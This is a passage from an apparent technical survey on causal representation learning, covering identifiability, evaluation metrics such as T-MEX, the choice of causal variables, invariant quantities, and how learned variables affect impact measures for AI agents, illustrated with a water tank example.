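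The test results form a table showing which true variables each learned variable depends on. Researchers compare this table with the one they expected, and T-MEX is the number of entries that differ. The expected table can come from an identifiability theorem, so if the theorem allows two variables to stay mixed as a block, that mixing doesn't count against the representation. A correct representation will usually score slightly above zero on average, because statistical tests sometimes give false positives.

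Yao, Huang and colleagues tested the score on three versions of a learned variable that was supposed to measure only Z1. The first came from a well-trained network and the second from a network stopped after 51 training steps. The third was the well-trained version with a little of Z2 and Z3 added.

| Version | T-MEX | R² for Z1 | R² for Z2 | R² for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
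| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² makes the well-trained version appear to contain a good deal of Z2 and Z3, more than the version that really does contain them. T-MEX ranks the three versions correctly. It also tracked the error when the learned variable was used to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another.

They then applied T-MEX to real videos of ants from a randomised experiment on whether a treatment changes how often ants groom each other. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise grooming and considered those with more than 80% accuracy. A classifier failed the test if its output still depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known, as it would if it mistook some visible trace of the treatment for grooming. On average, the classifiers that failed gave less accurate estimates of the treatment's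 effect. This is evidence that T-MEX is useful on real data, but people had labelled the grooming in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that a method can discover such a variable without such labels.

T-MEX can only be computed when the true values are known, and no test of the kind of independence it checks can detect every form of dependence. It also shows whether a variable is mixed, but not by how much. With enough data, it would count a learned level containing 1% of the valve as the same error as one containing mostly valve, though the first might be adequate for an impact measure.

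Missing variables are harder to detect. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC stayed at 1 when a representation kept only one of ten variables, because the score covered only the matched pair. T-MEX likewise checks only the learned variables it is given, so it counts no errors for a true variable that none of them is expected to measure. A representation of the robot's room could therefore get a perfect score on either measure with no information about the vase.

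## Whether there is one true set of causal variables

The theorems assume that true latent variables exist and that the learner knows how many there are. We know the true variables of the tank because we wrote its equations, and those of the light tunnel because a computer set them. When a robot films an ordinary room, nobody has written the room's equations or set its variables, so we need some other reason to think that one list of variables is the right one.

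### The same water, described twice

Suppose a hot pipe and a cold pipe feed a basin. One engineer describes the inflow by the hot flow H and the cold flow C. Another uses the total flow T = H + C and the hot share S = H/T. While water is running, each pair can be calculated from the other, so both descriptions contain the same information. *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2007) showed that two sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extended this to linear structural equation models and examined how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between the sets. "Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. To somebody who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would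 sound as artificial as "grue" does to us.

A realist would say that one description is still right, because hot and cold flow are physical features of two pipes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that talk of recovering the true latent factors depends on realism. Yao, Huang and colleagues treat learned variables as measurements of latent causal variables, and count a latent causal model as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies. Realism has the advantage that a learned variable can be wrong. For example, one that mixes the level with the valve measures the level badly, however well it accounts for the pixels. But to test a model against a randomised study, someone has to choose which variable to randomise.

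Another answer is that the variables depend on what people can do. With separate handles, turning the hot one changes only H in one description, but both T and S in the other. With a single-lever mixer, lifting the lever changes only the total and turning it changes only the share, so T and S are the natural variables even though the pipes are the same. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Mejia, 2022) takes a set of elementary actions as given and defines causal direction relative to it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) restates the definition as two conditions: every action must change exactly one variable's mechanism, and every variable must have at least one action of its own. It argues that the second condition is too strict. For example, doctors may be able to change who gets a treatment but not how the treatment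 works. The model is useful because the other mechanisms stay fixed, yet the definition would reject its graph.

Others treat the variables as a modelling choice. Halpern and Hitchcock wrote in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that "nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables". They still thought some choices were easier to defend than others, since a modeller can ask whether a model has enough variables, or whether including one variable requires including another. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes replacing the question of whether something is a cause with the question of whether to use it as one in a given type of study. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, takes a middle position. He assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and defends criteria for choosing that are broadly based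 on interventions.

These views also differ on how many variables there are. The theorems' assumptions give the realist some support. If the mixing function is smooth and invertible, the number of latent variables equals the number of independent ways the images can vary, so unlimited data would reveal it. But that number includes variation in everything the camera can see, down to each leaf of a houseplant. A learner limited to twenty variables in a furnished room has to leave out most of what moves, so the images will vary in ways its model can't represent.

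### Omar's three attempts

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that another question must be answered before experiments could settle the matter, and they introduce that question with an imaginary conversation.

Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which have the same joint distribution as the tank's valve and level. He is sure that no hidden factor affects both, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Sofia is certain that A causes B. She says that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its distribution N(0,1). Omar does something, but B varies widely, so Sofia tells him he hasn't set B to 5. He tries again and gets B = 5, but now A is always 1. Sofia says he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A has distribution N(0,1), and Sofia says she was right.

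She could hardly have been wrong, because she accepted an action as the intervention only when the result matched her prediction. Suppose Omar had asked somebody who believed that B causes A. That person would expect A to have an average of 2.5 and a variance of ½ when B is set to 5. They could respond to Omar's third result by saying that he had also intervened on A, and ask him to try again.

The conversation goes wrong because "intervene" has two meanings. An intervention is an operation on a model that replaces some mechanisms and keeps the rest. An action is something that happens in the world, such as picking up a hose. The model predicts the results of interventions, so to predict the result of an action, we also need a rule that maps each action to an intervention or to none. Given such a rule and a list of interventions, a model has *interventional validity* if it correctly predicts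 the result of every action that the rule maps to an intervention on the list.

Under the natural rule, which uses the model's own definition, an action counts as an intervention on the level if it gives the level the new mechanism in question, leaves every other mechanism alone, and creates no dependence that the graph forbids. But a variable's mechanism is defined relative to its parents, and the parents come from the model we are trying to test. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an action counts as an intervention exactly when its result equals the model's prediction for that intervention. Every model that fits the passive observations is then interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute it. This holds for both the true tank model and the reversed one, in which the level causes the valve.

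A model's ability to account for every experiment afterwards is therefore weak evidence for it. Jørgensen and colleagues call this ability *emulation*, meaning that for each action, the model contains some intervention that reproduces the result. If every action changes the distribution of the variables, a model with an arrow between every pair of variables can always do this.

### Requirements that conflict

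A better rule might seem easy to find. Jørgensen and colleagues take for granted that an action can't count as setting the level to 5 unless the level ends up at 5. They then list four further requirements, all of which sound reasonable:

- If an action's result matches the model's prediction for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions that have different predicted results.
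- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An action that creates a dependence the graph forbids counts as no intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose the rule counts an action as intervention d. By the last requirement, the result fits the graph, so the model contains some intervention b, perhaps on every variable at once, that reproduces the result exactly. If b is added to the list, the action counts as b because the results match, and it still counts as d because a longer list can't change that. An action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must predict the same result as b, which is the actual result. The prediction for d therefore could not have failed.

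At least one of the requirements has to be dropped. Dropping only the fourth doesn't help much, because models with an arrow between every pair of variables remain irrefutable. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a rule that drops only the third, but don't expect it to be useful. They put more effort into rules that drop one of the first two.

### Rules under which a model can fail

The *perfect-only rule* drops the first requirement and counts only perfect interventions, so a variable that still depends on its parents counts as untouched. A classic example about cholesterol shows how a model can fail. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In a stylised version, LDL and HDL are independent, each with distribution N(0,1), and the disease score is 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. Somebody who records only the total finds that the score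 rises by ½ on average for each extra unit, and concludes that total cholesterol causes heart disease. If a diet then raises average LDL by 1, the average total also rises by 1 and is still correlated with the disease, so the diet counts as an intervention on the total. The model predicts that the average score will rise by ½, but it rises by 2. If the diet had raised average HDL by 1 instead, the average score would have fallen by 1.

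Under the circular rule, a defender of the model could have replied that the diet also intervened on heart disease, but the perfect-only rule does not allow that reply. The failure also fits a criterion in the Alignment Forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, which calls a variable well chosen if its effect is the same however one changes it.

Good models can fail this rule too. Suppose an operator shifts the tank's valve to N(1,1) and half-blocks the pipe at the same time. The level still depends on the valve, so under the rule this counts as an intervention on the valve alone. The true model then predicts an average level of 1, but the actual average is 0.5. Half-blocking the pipe without touching the valve counts as no intervention, so the model makes no prediction about it.

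The *single-variable rule* drops the second requirement. An action that changes the level's mechanism counts as an intervention on the level, whatever else it changes. Omar's second attempt therefore counts as setting A to 1, as setting B to 5, and as doing both. Sofia's model makes wrong predictions for the first two interventions, so she would have to reject it even if A does cause B. A true model is safe from refutation under this rule when every available action changes only one mechanism, but a robot that operates the valve and the hose at the same time could refute the true model of the tank.

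| Action on the tank | Circular rule | Perfect-only rule | Single-variable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hose sets level to 5 | level | level | level |
| Pipe half-blocked | level | nothing | level |
| Valve shifted, pipe half-blocked | both | valve (prediction fails) | valve, level, both (first two fail) |
| Valve held at 1, level at 5 | both | both | valve, level, both (first two fail) |

The single-variable rule also rejects both possible arrows between total cholesterol and heart disease if the list includes shifts in the average of each, so the pair has no valid causal model under that rule.

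Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a compromise, which takes the actions that qualify under the single-variable rule and keeps only the simplest. For example, to learn how a week of smoking affects the heart, we would study people who only took up smoking, not people who also took up rigorous exercise. But the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, and whether the model is valid can depend on which measure we choose. In one example, a person who goes left can end up in any of three places, two with a reward and one with a penalty. A model that records only left or right predicts a reward with probability 2/3. If the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three places at random, the model is valid. If the simplest way is to walk to the nearest place, which has the penalty, the model is wrong because the person never gets a reward.

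Scientists often agree on what a proper experiment looks like without writing down a rule. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that such conventions can work, but doubt that they exist for variables newly learned by a network. They give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could train it on human feedback or on a written set of principles, and people share no intuition about whether these are the same intervention. They make an exception for the inside of a neural network, where the program itself is a causal model and it is clear what it means to set one neuron's activation.

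### What follows for learned variables

If every available action changes the mechanism of just one true variable, the true model is valid under the single-variable rule. Jørgensen and colleagues show that every CRL-equivalent representation then also has a valid model. For example, a learned level W2 = −10·V2 is as causal as V2, and its odd unit doesn't make its predictions less exact. An intervention that sets W2 to 3 is an action that leaves W2 at 3. Calling any one representation in this equivalence class the ground truth is therefore arbitrary.

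Recovering that class doesn't guarantee correct predictions for new actions, though. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which A causes B, each has variance 1, and their correlation is ½. The learner sees a linear mixture of them in three environments:

| Environment | Average A | Average B | Correlation | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | ½ | yes |
| Action 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | yes |
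| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | ½ | no |

Actions 1 and 2 are perfect interventions on A and B, so the theorem of Squires and colleagues identifies the model up to order and scale. Suppose someone then takes action 3, which gives A the same distribution as action 1 did. Under either non-circular rule it counts as the same intervention, so the model predicts an average B of ½, but the actual average is 1. The theorem's conditions apply only to the environments used in training, while interventional validity depends on every action anyone can take.

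Representations outside the class can be valid too. Suppose two pipes with independent inflows X1 and X2 feed a tank whose level is X3 = X1 + X2 + U3, and people can set either inflow or both. Setting both also counts as setting X1 alone, so the three-variable model fails the single-variable rule. Replacing the two inflows with their total gives a two-variable model that is valid for every intervention on its variables. If people could only set one inflow at a time, both models would be valid. Experiments therefore don't determine whether this tank has two variables or three, even though the result of an impact measure that counts changed variables depends on this.

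Validity alone is also too easy to achieve. A representation that outputs 0 for every image is a causal representation by Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, because no action counts as an intervention on it and so no prediction can fail. An impact measure built on it would never penalise anything. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest further criteria but leave open how to choose among them. These include discarding little information, having a prespecified number of variables, allowing a separate intervention on each variable, and helping with chosen tasks. The criterion that matters most for the vase is that the representation should contain particular aspects of the world, which somebody has to specify in advance.

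### Sparse changes as a tie-breaker

A realist can reply that the choice is less free than this makes it look. In the right description, the mechanisms are independent modules, and most actions change only a few of them. Anyone who watched people use the two-handled tap would notice that each turn changes only one of H and C, but changes both T and S. Many of the identifiability theorems use sparse changes of this kind, which can rule out a great many bad descriptions.

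Sparsity doesn't always single out one set of variables. It doesn't distinguish the water level from the substitute V2 + c·V1, because a soft intervention that changes one variable's mechanism in the first description also changes just one in the second. The mixer lever raises a different problem, because it makes T and S the sparse description of the same pipes. The realist could reasonably add the lever's two positions to the model as causes of H and C, but then changing the tap has added variables to the list.

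Coordinated actions can even make sparsity favour the wrong causal direction. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case that we can picture as two switches. Each is on half the time, they agree 60% of the time, and the first actually influences the second. An action that turns the second switch on also sets the first to be on 60% of the time, and one that turns the second off sets the first to be on 40% of the time. An action that sets the first switch leaves the second on half the time, overriding its usual response to the first. In the true model, each of these actions changes two mechanisms. In a model where the second switch influences the first, each changes only one, so only the reversed model is valid under the single-variable rule.

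The realist's best answer is that nature doesn't coordinate its changes like this, and some researchers have proposed the absence of such fine-tuning as a basic property of causal models. That assumption is plausible for weather or cells, but less safe for an agent with a goal, which may adjust several things together because their effects fit. Sparse, independent mechanisms are good evidence about variables when the actions are varied and uncoordinated, but the variables they identify are relative to those actions.

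### Actions nobody has tried

An agent that is penalized for its impact has to predict what an action would do before taking it, and often before anyone has taken it. Two models can make the same predictions for every recorded environment but different predictions for the next one. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) proves when such a difference is impossible.

Yi and colleagues describe each environment by its log-ratio to normal operation, Δ(v) = log p(v | environment) − log p(v | normal), where v stands for the latent values. Suppose two models agree on all the recorded environments. Yi and colleagues prove that the models also agree on a new environment if and only if the translation between their latent variables also matches up their log-ratios for that environment. This isn't guaranteed in general, so a model may describe a robot's first six commands perfectly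 and assign any effect at all to a seventh that the robot has never used.

Candidate models that agree on old actions will also agree on new ones if they all relate the new actions to the old in the same way. Suppose setting a dial to k gives the valve variable v1 the distribution N(k,1). The log-ratio of the densities at settings k and 0 is then k·v1 − k²/2, which is proportional to k apart from a term that doesn't depend on v1. If every candidate model assumes this proportionality, those that agree at settings 0 and 1 must also agree at setting 3. If the real dial sticks at 2, all of them will be wrong about setting 3.

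Independent mechanisms also link the effects of separate interventions to their combined effect. When two interventions change different mechanisms, and each has the same effect in combination as on its own, their log-ratios add, so the ratios multiply. Compared with normal running, an image of the tank with the valve at 1 and the level at 2 is 1.65 times as common when the valve shifts to N(1,1), and 0.54 times as common when the pipe is half-blocked. With both changes, it must be 1.65 × 0.54 ≈ 0.88 times as common. Any models that agree on the three recorded weeks therefore agree on the combination, even if nobody has tried it.

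Interactions between actions are allowed if they are limited. If ten on-off actions affect the log-density only individually or in pairs, the distributions under the 56 combinations of two or fewer actions determine those under all 1,024. None of this helps the model that failed on action 3, because that action gives B a mechanism that neither training action produced. Predicting the effect of a new action also still requires knowing which interventions it combines. If blocking the pipe raises the pressure and forces the valve open, the effect of blocking the pipe and opening the valve together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

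Yi and colleagues also assume that every environment gives positive probability density to the same latent values. This excludes holding the level at exactly 1, since almost every other state then becomes impossible. It also excludes actions that make a previously impossible state possible, such as a robot breaking a vase that was intact in every recording.

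## Quantities that every equivalent representation agrees on

Suppose two laboratories train models on the same footage of the tank. Laboratory A's learned level is V2 and laboratory B's is 10·V2. Both models fit the footage perfectly and would fit any further footage equally well. The laboratories give different numbers for the level in a particular frame, but they agree on whether the level is independent of the valve.

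Xi and Bloem-Reddy turned this observation into a test for any use of a representation. They define a *task* as a selection step, which picks some latent values (usually by decoding an image), followed by a calculation with those values. A task is an *identifiable task* if every model that fits the data equally well gives the same answer. In symbols, the condition is

t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

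for every model θ′ that fits as well as θ. Here a model is a mixing function together with a latent distribution, x is a set of images, s is the selection and t is the calculation.

To test whether a task is identifiable, we recode the variables with each transformation that the identifiability theorem does not rule out and repeat the task. If the answer changes under any of them, the task is not identifiable. Every task is identifiable in a model with no remaining ambiguity, but only some are when ambiguity remains.

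### Setting, shifting and comparing

A learned causal model might simulate an intervention by setting the level to 5 and generating the resulting image. Laboratory A's model draws a tank with the level at 5, and laboratory B's draws one with the level at 0.5. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that the chosen number has no inherent meaning in either model. The 5 does not come from an image, so it stays the same when the variables are recoded.

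A common way to demonstrate disentanglement is to infer an image's latent variables, add a fixed amount to one of them and generate a new image. The new image generally differs between equivalent representations too. Adding 1 raises the water by one unit in laboratory A and by a tenth of a unit in laboratory B. With a curved scale, the rise would also depend on the starting level. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the new image is the same for every starting image, variable and amount only if the remaining ambiguities are shifts, so that only the zero points are unknown.

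The laboratories can avoid the problem by taking their values from images. Each takes the valve opening from one photograph and the level from another, then generates the combined picture. The pictures match because each laboratory's mixing function undoes the scale it used to decode the photographs. This works for elementwise reparametrisation but not for the surrounded-node ambiguity, under which the learned level could be V2 + V1. Suppose the valve is at 1 in the first photograph, and the valve and level are both at 0 in the second. The combined picture should show the level at 0. The substitute model takes V2 + V1 = 0 from the second photograph, so with the valve at 1 it puts the level at −1.

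Elementwise reparametrisation also doesn't change whether two variables are independent, so tests of independence remain valid. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that the method of finding an arrow's direction from recovered noise terms therefore works even though the scales of those terms are unknown. Mixing variables can change independence, however. In the hose week, the valve is independent of V2 but not of V2 + V1.

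### Learned variables in a causal calculation

Yao, Huang and colleagues apply much the same test to causal estimates. They call a learned representation a *causally valid measurement* for a particular formula if the formula gives the same result with the learned variables as with the true ones. A representation can therefore be valid for one causal question but not another. Their test differs from Xi and Bloem-Reddy's mainly in comparing the learned variables with the true ones instead of with another fitted model.

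An *average treatment effect* is the change in the average outcome per unit change in the treatment. In the tank, rescaling the learned variables to α1·V1 and α2·V2 changes the effect from 1 to α2/α1.

A curved scale can even make a constant effect look variable. Suppose the learned level is V2 + V2³, a smooth and invertible change of scale. When somebody sets the valve to v, its average is 4v + v³, so the slope is 4 at v = 0 and 7 at v = 1. The data give no reason to prefer the scale on which the effect is constant.

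Learned variables are more useful when they only help to estimate an effect between two other quantities. Suppose an engineer logs whether a pipe has a filter and how fast the water flows. Operators fit the filter more often when the water is muddy, and mud also slows the flow, but only a camera records the mud. Half of the days are muddy:

| Water | Days with filter | Flow without filter | Flow with filter |
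|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | 10 | 12 |
| Muddy | 80% | 4 | 6 |

The average flow is 7.2 on days with the filter and 8.8 on days without it, so the filter seems to slow the water. Mud is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The engineer can adjust for it by comparing days with the same amount of mud and then averaging over all days, which shows that the filter raises the flow by 2. Any invertible rescaling of the learned mud variable gives the same estimate, because days with equal amounts of mud still have equal learned values.

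Some mixing is also harmless. If mud and water temperature are both confounders, the representation may mix them with each other, since days that match on both learned variables also match on both true ones. But if it mixes in a variable from outside the group, days with the same learned value may differ in mud. In Yao, Huang and colleagues' simulation, such mixing made the effect estimates more biased.

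These guarantees apply to the adjustment formula, but some methods of estimating it may still be sensitive to the confounder's scale. Yao, Huang and colleagues adjusted with linear regression, which can leave some of the confounding in place if that scale is curved. An engineer who doesn't know the scale should use a more flexible method.

A learned variable can also serve as an *instrument*, which affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no causes with the outcome. Suppose gauges record the tank's level T and its outflow Y, and an unseen leak affects both. If the valve I is independent of the leak and affects the outflow only through the level, and the level's effect on the outflow is linear, then

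effect of T on Y = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I)

where Cov is the covariance. Recording the valve in a unit a tenth the size multiplies both covariances by ten and leaves the effect unchanged. A curved scale also gives the same effect as long as the denominator isn't zero.

### The strength of an arrow

The size of the valve's effect on the level depends on the units used for each, but the effect's strength can be measured in units of information. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) treat an arrow as a wire carrying a signal from cause to effect. They cut the wire and feed the loose end random values drawn from the cause's usual distribution, independently of its actual value. The *causal influence* is the KL divergence of the original distribution from the one after the cut.

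Their example of a cut involves a vaccine that older people request more often but that often fails in old age. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention.

In the tank, cutting the arrow replaces V2 = V1 + U2 with V2 = V1′ + U2, where V1′ is an independent copy of the valve opening. The level then has distribution N(0,2) whatever the valve is doing, where before it had N(v1,1). The causal influence is the average, over normal running, of the logarithm of the ratio between these two densities:

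½·ln 2 − ½·E[U2²] + ¼·E[V2²] = ½·ln 2 − ½ + ½ = 0.347 nats

Here E denotes an average, and a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The result equals half a bit.

von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that CRL equivalence preserves the causal influence of every arrow. Reordering the variables moves each value along with its arrow. Rescaling the level multiplies its density before and after the cut by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. Laboratory B's level, for example, has distribution N(10·v1,100) before the cut and N(0,200) after it, which again gives 0.347. Rescaling the valve only relabels the values that go into the wire.

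The surrounded-node ambiguity breaks this result. If the learned level is W2 = V2 + V1, its equation is W2 = 2·V1 + U2 and its variance is 5, so the causal influence becomes ½·ln 5 = 0.805 nats. For a general mixture V2 + c·V1, the influence is

½·ln(1 + (1 + c)²)

which can be any positive number. The data show that the arrow exists but say nothing about its strength.

No invertible recoding can change the KL divergence between two given distributions. For instance, the week with the valve at N(1,1) diverges from normal running by 0.5 nats whether V2 or V2 + V1 is used as the level. But causal influence compares a recorded distribution with one that the model constructs, and it can differ between the two models because they construct different distributions. Cutting the substitute's arrow gives W2 = 2·V1′ + U2, which in the true variables is V2 = 2·V1′ + U2 − V1, so the cut makes the true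 level fall as the valve opens.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest using causal influence to detect changes in hidden mechanisms between experiments. Half-blocking the pipe, so that V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2, reduces the influence from 0.347 to 0.112 nats, and every CRL-equivalent representation shows the same fall. With surrounded-node ambiguity, the direction of the change is uncertain too. For c = −1.25, the same half-blocking raises the influence from 0.030 to 0.223 nats.

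With two variables, causal influence equals *mutual information*, the amount we learn about one variable by knowing the other. With more causes, the two measures can differ. Suppose two valves feed the tank equally and almost always have the same opening. Once we know one opening, we learn almost nothing more about the level from the other. Cutting the arrow from either valve would still change how the level behaves, and each valve's causal influence is about 0.347 nats.

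Causal influence also depends on how much the cause normally varies. If the valve's variance were ¼ instead of 1, the influence would fall to 0.112 nats, although opening the valve by one unit would raise the water just as much as before. A valve that nobody touches therefore has almost no causal influence, even if opening it would flood the room. Janzing and colleagues call this factual influence and distinguish it from potential influence, which they measure by *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any distribution of the cause could produce. Channel capacity is also unaffected by elementwise reparametrisation, but they prefer the factual measure, partly because channel capacity can depend heavily on settings that rarely or never occur in the data.

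The number also doesn't show whether opening the valve raises or lowers the water, since 10·V2 and −10·V2 give the same result. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) argues that a causal measure is more useful in practice when it answers an easily interpretable question. This number is based on what would happen if the wire carried random values, which is not what most people want to know about a valve. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure of causal strength must have the properties they chose.

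### Distances in the units of the images

We can also measure change in the images instead of in the latent variables. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) describes this as the classic geometric answer to non-identifiability. To find the distance between two states, we draw a path between them in latent space, generate the image at many points along it, and add up the differences between successive images. The distance is the smallest total over all such paths.

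*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) proves that every equivalent model gives the same distance between two images, measured along the surface of possible images. The mixing functions must be smooth and one-to-one and must produce the same set of images, but the latent variables can differ between models by any smooth, invertible transformation. Two equivalent models describe the same surface with different coordinates, as two map projections describe the same globe. Straight-line distance between latent values is identifiable only if the surface is flat, meaning that it could be unrolled without stretching.

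They tested this by training 30 models from different random seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Relative to their averages, path lengths varied less between models than straight-line distances did. This held for a small model of handwritten digits, which satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and for a larger model of celebrity faces, which was not guaranteed to be one-to-one. The result for faces suggests that the method is useful in some cases where the theorem's assumptions are not guaranteed to hold.

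Path length is also better than counting changed pixels. When a ball rolls across a plain background, the pixel difference from the starting image stops growing once the ball has cleared its original position, while the path length keeps growing. But someone still has to choose how to compare neighbouring images, and giving red pixels more weight would change the distances. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier. Their reply is convincing for gauge readings, but a camera measures brightness, so a passing cloud can still count as a larger change than a cracked vase.

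The method also makes it hard to split a change into independent factors because, as Syrota and colleagues note, its geometry has no preferred coordinates. It can measure how far apart two images of the tank are, but not how much of that distance is due to the valve. Identifiability alone doesn't make a distance useful. As they point out, a distance that equals 0 for identical states and 1 for all others is identifiable but gives very little information.

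### Fixing the scale

To answer questions in litres or centimetres, we need to fix the scale of the learned variables, most simply by measuring the true quantities directly. If the learned level is known to be a linear function of the true one, two gauge readings are enough. For example, if the gauge reads 0 when the learned level W2 is 3, and 1 when W2 is 13, the true level is (W2 − 3)/10. If the relationship is nonlinear, we need readings across the whole range.

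Gauge readings can also remove mixing. If the learned level is V2 + V1, an engineer can fit the gauge readings to both learned variables and find that the true level is W2 − W1. For the fit to separate level from valve opening, the labelled frames must include different levels at the same opening and different openings at the same level.

Estimating an average treatment effect requires measuring both the treatment and the outcome directly. In the ant experiment, the experimenters assigned the treatment and people labelled the grooming. A robot that logs its own pump setting already measures the treatment directly, so it needs a gauge only for the outcome. But somebody must know in advance which variables matter and have an instrument or a human label for each.

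The other way is to fix the latent distributions before training, as factor analysis does. Xi and Bloem-Reddy extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. With one environment, rotations and other ambiguities usually remain. But if the fixed distributions belong to an exponential family with K parameters, K + 1 suitably different environments determine every latent value exactly, including the variables' order, direction and units, for any one-to-one mixing function.

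For the tank, three weeks are enough. We fix normal running as in the original equations. In the second week the operator opens the valve one unit further on average, and in the third a trickle of water raises the average level by one unit at every valve opening. For an image with valve v1 and level v2, the logarithms of how many times as common it is in the second and third weeks as in normal running are

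v1 − ½ and v2 − v1 − ½

If both are 0.5, the valve must be at 1 and the level at 2. No reordering, change of unit or mixing is possible. The third week is only a soft intervention, so the surrounded-node ambiguity would remain if the learner also had to estimate the distributions.

One objection is that this settles the matter by convention. A designer who instead fixed the equation as W2 = 2·W1 + U2, with the same changes in the other two weeks, would get V2 + V1 as the level. That model would fit the images equally well and would also be unique. Everyone who adopts the same convention gets the same answer, but this doesn't show that the answer is the height of the water.

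Xi and Bloem-Reddy's other construction has the same problem. They fix the latent distribution and require the mixing function to be *triangular*: the first measurement depends only on the first latent variable, the second only on the first two, and so on, and each measurement increases with its own latent variable. One environment is then enough, but there must be as many measurements as latent variables, which rules out an ordinary camera. Suppose we apply the method to direct readings of valve and level, with independent standard Gaussians as the latent variables. As with Darmois's construction, listing the valve first gives the noise terms, and listing the level first gives the rotated noises, up to direction. The answer is unique for each order, and the two answers differ only because the order does.

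Xi and Bloem-Reddy accept that fixed distributions raise questions of interpretation, and they leave open how to choose them. They suggest letting the intended task guide the choice, or learning the distributions and then freezing them. They also recommend publishing the frozen values so that others can reproduce the results. The frozen distributions for a few environments act as anchors, and the distributions in new environments can still be learned.

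The unit is a convention, as the objection says, but the procedure is not entirely arbitrary, because the data can contradict some of what the designer fixes. If the operator had opened the valve two standard deviations further, the logarithm of the frequency ratio would have a variance of 4 in normal running, not 1, and the fixed model would fit badly. Centimetres are a convention too, but a centimetre is the same length in every room, while a unit based on the normal variation of the water level depends on how much the water moved in that dataset. If one tank's level usually varies by 1 centimetre and another's by 10, a change of one learned unit means ten times as much water movement in the second tank. Laboratories working with the same data therefore need only a shared convention, but comparing different tanks requires a gauge.

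The table below shows which quantities stay the same when the two laboratories have matched their variables but neither has fixed a scale. Matching the variables prevents disagreements caused by reordering. The last column allows any smooth, invertible mixing of all the latent variables.

| Quantity | Linear scale | Curved scale | Surrounded-node ambiguity | Any smooth mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
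| Image with the level set to 5 | no | no | no | no |
| Image with the level raised by 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Image with the valve from one photograph and the level from another | yes | yes | no | no |
| Whether valve and level are independent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Average effect of valve on level | no | no | no | no |
| Effect between two gauges, adjusted for learned confounders | yes | yes | only if mixing stays among the confounders | only if mixing stays among the confounders |
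| Causal influence of valve on level | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shortest path between two images, in image units | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| KL divergence between two recorded weeks | yes | yes | yes | yes |

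## Impact measures tested against each ambiguity

If the footage of a tank can't show whether a learned level is in centimetres or litres, the unit shouldn't affect how an agent treats the tank. The same goes for every other ambiguity that the data leave open. A penalty computed from learned variables therefore needs up to four invariances:

- *Order.* Retraining may swap the valve and the level. A penalty that adds up the changes in all variables survives the swap, but one that gives extra weight to "variable 2" may end up protecting a different part of the tank.
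- *Scale.* Even perfect interventions leave each variable with an unknown unit, direction and curvature, so the penalty should survive any elementwise reparametrisation.
- *Mixing with surrounding parents.* A learner that has only soft interventions may use V2 + c·V1 as its level, for almost any number c.
- *Splitting and merging.* One model may list two inflows where another lists their total, and both may predict the effects of actions correctly.

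The last problem doesn't arise in the identifiability theorems, because they assume a fixed number of variables, but it does arise in a real room. An agent may also move to a finer or coarser model as it learns. Naiff and Goel warn that its evaluation of impact could then drift from what people regard as impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that designers may have no control over how finely an advanced system divides the world.

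Most proposals give the agent its task reward minus λ times the measured impact, where the designer chooses λ. If a recoding makes every action's measured impact ten times as large, the designer can compensate by dividing λ by ten. But if it makes one action's measured impact larger relative to another's, no choice of λ will undo the change.

Research on impact measures and research on identifiability appear to have developed separately. One likely reason is that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out, and a grid world's variables are already defined. The papers that proposed the measures therefore don't report the results for the tank below, which are calculated from the published definitions.

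### Distances between states

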